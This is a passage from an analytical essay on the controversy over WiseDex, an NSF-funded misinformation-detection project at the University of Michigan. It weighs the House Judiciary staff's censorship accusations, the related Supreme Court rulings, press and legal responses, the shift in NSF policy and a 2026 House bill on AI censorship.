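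Eisen's side has the stronger argument about WiseDex as it was actually used. *Norwood* concerned schools that were already discriminating with the state's help, whereas there is no sign that any platform used WiseDex on a single post. When Issa pressed Fang to agree that the Track F grants abridged speech, Fang said only that "the potential is there", and that he would object if there was evidence of anyone using the programmes for censorship. Issa answered that "clearly there was", but there is no such evidence for WiseDex. The constitutional argument would be much stronger if an agency had submitted a claim about its own conduct and then pressured a platform to act on the resulting entry.

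The Supreme Court decided two relevant cases a few months after the report came out. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (June 2024), two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressuring platforms to suppress posts about COVID and elections. The Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not shown that particular officials had caused the restrictions they complained of or were likely to cause more. The majority noted that platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and often used their own judgment. It did not decide whether the officials had broken the law, but the three dissenters thought the White House probably had.

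A lawsuit over WiseDex would have failed at the same point, since nobody had had a post removed because of it. Even if platforms had adopted the tool, a user would have struggled to prove that a label resulted from an NSF grant and not from the company's own policy. This helps the project's defenders, but it also gives some support to Armstrong's complaint that indirect methods are hard to challenge.

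*Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024) concerned laws in Texas and Florida that limited how large platforms could moderate content. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, but a majority explained that a platform exercises its own First Amendment rights when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its standards. On that view, a company that used a WiseDex entry to apply its own rule about vaccine claims would be making a protected choice, and the user whose post it moderated would have no constitutional complaint against it. Neither case involved research grants, but critics of the NSF can also cite the decision because the majority warned strongly against letting the government reshape private speech to suit its own idea of a good balance.

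Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, wrote separately about a question the Court had left open. She asked whether any human being with First Amendment rights has really chosen to exclude a particular message when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content. The first WiseDex design would have raised a similar problem, because a company that relied on it would have been acting on software's prediction of what an outside jury would decide.

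## How the researchers and others answered, and what followed

The House staff accused the NSF of paying for censorship tools. They also used emails and meeting notes about press coverage to argue that the agency had tried to hide what it was doing.

### Dealing with the press, 2021 to 2023

Track F attracted critical coverage from its first month. Campus Reform put "misinformation" in quotation marks in the headline of its September 2021 article, but both the agency and the researchers spoke to the outlet. Resnick described the planned juries, and Michael Wagner, who led the Course Correct project at Wisconsin, confirmed that his team would probably test its corrections on Twitter and Facebook. The article also reported that the tests would use "ad-purchasing, automated bots, and online influencers".

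As hostile coverage continued, the NSF began discussing media strategy with its grantees. The House staff printed notes from two of these planning sessions. According to The College Fix, another conservative higher-education outlet, the notes advised researchers to present their work as "pro-democracy" and "non-ideological", draw their examples from both sides, and use sports metaphors. A media blacklist was also discussed, but Resnick objected that this "would be bad optics". In January 2023 a journalist asked whether Twitter used WiseDex. The NSF advised ignoring hostile requests.

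The staff read all this as a cover-up, part of the NSF's "repeated efforts to hide its actions and avoid political and media scrutiny". Some of the evidence suggests that the agency spoke more plainly in private. The law professor Jonathan Turley, who backs the staff's reading, quotes an email in which Michael Pozmantier of the NSF called Track F the "Accelerator track focused on combating mis/disinformation". Its public name was "Trust and Authenticity in Communication Systems". Turley (2024) says the emails show the sweeping agenda behind the grants. The advice to sound "non-ideological" also looks worse given whom Search Lit, the MIT project, was for. By the staff's account, it was for groups its researchers thought especially vulnerable to misinformation, including conservatives and military families, along with minorities, rural Americans and older adults.

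But the NSF had always been open about the purpose of Track F. Its public call for proposals singled out misinformation as a threat, the Michigan award had "Misinformation Judgments" in its title, and the university announced the grant on its websites. Pozmantier's email therefore added little to what was already public. Most of the notes are ordinary media training, and the advice to pick examples from both parties is sensible for scientists who want both parties to listen.

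The blacklist is harder to defend, because a public agency should not choose which reporters to answer according to their politics. The College Fix describes discussions of a blacklist and does not report that anyone adopted one. But ignoring hostile requests could have had much the same effect. Resnick deserves some credit for objecting, even if the reason he gave was how a blacklist would look. That may have been the argument most likely to persuade people worried about publicity.

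The advice to stay silent was also bad for WiseDex. As far as anyone can tell, the true answer to the question about Twitter was no. Saying so prominently in January 2023 would have put the best fact in the project's defence on record a year before the House report. The emails show that the agency was nervous about its image and sometimes evasive, but not that it concealed the WiseDex grant or lied about what the project did.

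### Answers to the House report

The College Fix emailed senior members of the three university teams the month after the report came out. Resnick referred the outlet to the WiseDex website. Wagner wrote that it was interesting to appear in a report about censorship "when our project censors exactly no one."

Wagner's defence is a good one for Course Correct, which was meant to help journalists and others correct false claims. WiseDex had not been used to censor anyone either, but only because no platform is known to have used it. The same defence would not have been enough for Resnick, because WiseDex's intended customers included the people who remove posts.

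The WiseDex website would have given readers who already suspected the project of being a censorship tool no reason to change their minds. It said that platforms enforced their policies unevenly, "especially for non-English content", and that WiseDex would help them flag more posts. Its video showed platforms attaching warnings to posts or taking them down, with claims about the dangers of COVID vaccines as the example.

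The team had announced on the site that the NSF had not funded Phase II. The College Fix left this out and repeated the staff's "multi-million-dollar grants". The Washington Examiner, also a conservative outlet, had reported on the day of the release that WiseDex did not get second-round funding. The staff's omission was therefore easy to spot, but it had little effect on later accounts of the project.

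No fuller public reply has come to light from Resnick, Amy Zhang, David Rand, Adam Berinsky or the University of Michigan. The Center for Social Media Responsibility's *Projects* page still has the slogan "Enabling fast, comprehensive misinformation enforcement", dates the project 2021–2023 and doesn't mention the controversy. The lack of a fuller reply matters because only the people who wrote the October 2021 pitch can say what they meant by "the difficult responsibility of censorship".

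Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, because researchers had good reason to avoid a public argument with a committee that could demand their correspondence. Wagner received a letter from Jordan asking for documents, then a subpoena the following month, according to *Misinformation research plows ahead*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison summary of an Inside Higher Ed article. In the letter, Jordan compared the NSF programme to attempts by other agencies "to use grants to outsource censorship to third parties."

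An NSF spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the agency "does not engage in censorship" and has no role in content policies. The spokesperson added that the NSF, following statute and guidance from Congress, had invested in research on technologies that allow things like deepfakes, so that policymakers could make informed decisions about regulation. The first statement is true of WiseDex, but the second hardly describes it, because the project had little to do with deepfakes and was designed to help companies enforce their rules, not to inform legislators.

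The agency had given a fuller defence in a letter of June 2023, eight months before the report. It said that the grants had gone through merit review, in which experts assess competing proposals, and that Congress had asked for work on the subject. It also pointed out that the NSF had selected the topic in 2020, when Donald Trump was president. This is evidence against the idea that the Biden administration invented Track F to silence its opponents. But the NSF made the awards in 2021, under Biden, and choosing a broad topic does not commit an agency to every project that later fits it. Merit review does not resolve the constitutional complaint either, because a technically excellent proposal can still be an improper use of public money. And because the letter predated the report, it could not address how the staff presented the evidence.

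Democrats on the House Science Committee, which oversees the NSF, replied the day after the release. Zoe Lofgren of California, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Haley Stevens of Michigan called the report a "baseless partisan attack". Their statement, *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024), compared the report to earlier Republican attacks on climate scientists. They said the targeted scientists, some of them students, had faced intimidation by the Judiciary Committee and "death threats by online mobs". They also warned that Congress was helping China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which target Americans with disinformation.

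The threats, if the three members described them accurately, are a serious harm caused by this kind of publicity, whatever one thinks of the research. But the statement did not mention WiseDex or try to explain the pitch. The argument about foreign adversaries also fits WiseDex poorly, because a claim profile would have matched a post by what it claimed, regardless of who wrote it. Many of the posts WiseDex was built to find would have come from Americans stating their sincere opinions, which is why the project was controversial.

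### The subpoena and the requests for records

On 6 February 2024 Jordan subpoenaed the NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, to find out how far officials had "coerced, pressured, worked with, or relied upon" technology companies and third parties to censor speech. Those verbs cover both unconstitutional conduct, such as coercing a company to delete lawful posts, and routine conduct, since an agency has to work with every university it funds. Jordan also complained that the NSF had produced no records of its communications with the organisations it paid, although his committee already had documents showing such communications. The committee had therefore probably obtained at least some of the emails in its report from the grantees.

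In December 2024 the Select Subcommittee published another report, on "Censorship's Next Frontier". Harriet Hageman of Wyoming, a Republican who served on the subcommittee, summarises this report and the February one in an opinion article, *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* (Hageman, 2026). The passages she takes from the December report are about federal influence over AI models. The staff argued that the Biden administration had pushed companies to "advance equity" and reduce "harmful and biased outputs", and that the companies had let the government inspect models before release. This differs from the worry about WiseDex, which would have used AI to find things that people wrote. Hageman relies on the February report for the charge about NSF-funded tools.

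On 29 January 2025, Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF), a conservative Christian legal organisation, sent public records requests to the University of Michigan and four other public universities. *ADF presses five major universities for records on government censorship* (ADF, 2025) says the group wanted the universities' communications with federal officials, social media companies and foundations. A month later, ADF asked the NSF for its communications with Michigan, Wisconsin, MIT and Meedan from 2018 onwards. Mathew Hoffmann, an ADF lawyer, said Jordan's subcommittee had spurred the effort: "We're kind of picking up the fight".

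The Federalist's *Conservative Legal Group Launches Project To Expose Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2025), which quotes Hoffmann, describes WiseDex in the present tense as a tool that "enables" enforcement, although the project had ended about two years earlier. The College Fix's *Legal group seeks info on universities' role in 'censorship-industrial complex'* quotes Hoffmann as saying that universities had built tools to identify and take down speech "that the federal government has disfavored", and adds that Michigan had not answered its request for comment in a month. Hoffmann's statement is wrong about WiseDex on the main point, because the government's dislike of a claim was not a criterion, although agencies could suggest claims for the database.

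The best defence of the researchers in this period came from Just Security's *Academic misinformation researchers under attack*, which is about another university. It argues that such campaigns follow a pattern in which critics demand internal documents, "cherry-pick and distort" them, and then use investigations and lawsuits to wear the researchers down. It also describes a rebuttal by Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, which had received a request from ADF too. The Observatory argues that moderating content is not the same as censorship, that researchers do not do the moderating, and that accepting a federal grant does not make a research centre an arm of the government.

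Michigan could use the last of these with little change, because the NSF did not choose the claims or the juries. The first works for warning labels, which add information, but less well for removals, which WiseDex would also have supported.

The second answer is the weakest for WiseDex. The Observatory says that it does not work with governments or platforms on "moderation policies or decisions". The Michigan team wanted to work with platforms on moderation, supplying the claims, search terms and jury verdicts while platforms made the final decisions. It also planned to publish report cards on companies that moderated too little. The House staff had complained that misinformation researchers try to create bad publicity for platforms that do not act fast enough. The report cards would have supported that complaint better than anything in the staff's passage on WiseDex, but they were in the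 Phase II proposal, which the passage does not cite.

### The change in federal policy

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship*. In it, he accused the Biden administration of suppressing speech online, often by "exerting substantial coercive pressure on third parties, such as social media companies". The order forbids using federal resources to "engage in or facilitate any conduct that would unconstitutionally abridge" an American's free speech.

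Read literally, this adds little to the Constitution, which already forbids the government from abridging free speech. It also doesn't settle the dispute about WiseDex, because the two sides disagree about whether paying for such a tool would be unconstitutional.

On 18 April 2025 Panchanathan, the NSF director whom Jordan had subpoenaed the year before, issued a new statement of priorities. NSF's *Updates on priorities* (2025), the guidance published with it, says the agency will not support research meant to combat misinformation that "could be used to infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights" of Americans.

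"Could be used" is a much easier test to meet than the order's "would", because an official could use almost any method for finding false claims to find inconvenient ones. The NSF also changed a phrase from the order, in which Trump accused the previous administration of advancing "the Government's preferred narrative" on matters of public debate. The NSF wrote "a preferred narrative", leaving out the government. The change matters for a project like WiseDex, where a jury or a company, not an official, would have decided which claims were false.

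WiseDex would almost certainly fail the new test. Its defenders could say that no official controlled it, but they could not rule out that an official might have exploited it. On this point the NSF's funding policy now matches the House staff's view of the risk, whether or not their report caused the change. Nextgov's *NSF begins terminating select grant funding* (2025) attributes the change to the president's order.

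The agency also cancelled existing grants. Its guidance lists "misinformation/disinformation" among the subjects of terminated awards, but does not say that each project had to threaten speech to be terminated. Researchers could not appeal to the NSF, which explained that it was not alleging misconduct or a breach of the grant's terms, only that the awards no longer matched its priorities. The cancellations are therefore not evidence that the researchers had violated anyone's rights. In June 2025 a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction that led to the reinstatement of some terminated awards. None of this affected WiseDex, which had ended in 2023.

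### Hageman's bill

Hageman wants to let people sue the officials involved. wtfvote.us' *To provide for a right of action against Federal employees for violations* (2026) records that she introduced her bill, H.R. 9279, on 11 June 2026, and that the House referred it to the Judiciary Committee. There is no sign of further action, and the bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

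Rep. Harriet Hageman's Preventing AI Censorship Act would allow lawsuits against federal employees who violate First Amendment rights in connection with "the use or development of artificial intelligence". The bill mainly targets officials who press AI companies to filter viewpoints, distort content or spy on users, according to her office's announcement, *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*. The announcement also cites a framework that Trump released in March 2026, in which he asked Congress to stop the government from coercing AI providers for partisan ends.

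In July, Hageman used the February 2024 report to argue for the bill. She wrote that the government had spent tax money "to design and deploy powerful new AI tools to censor speech". WiseDex was designed with tax money but was not deployed.

The word "development" in the bill's title might cover an NSF official who approved a grant like Michigan's. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the official violated the First Amendment and, as in *Murthy v. Missouri*, establish standing. Congress can create a new right to sue, but it cannot waive the requirement that a plaintiff show a concrete injury.
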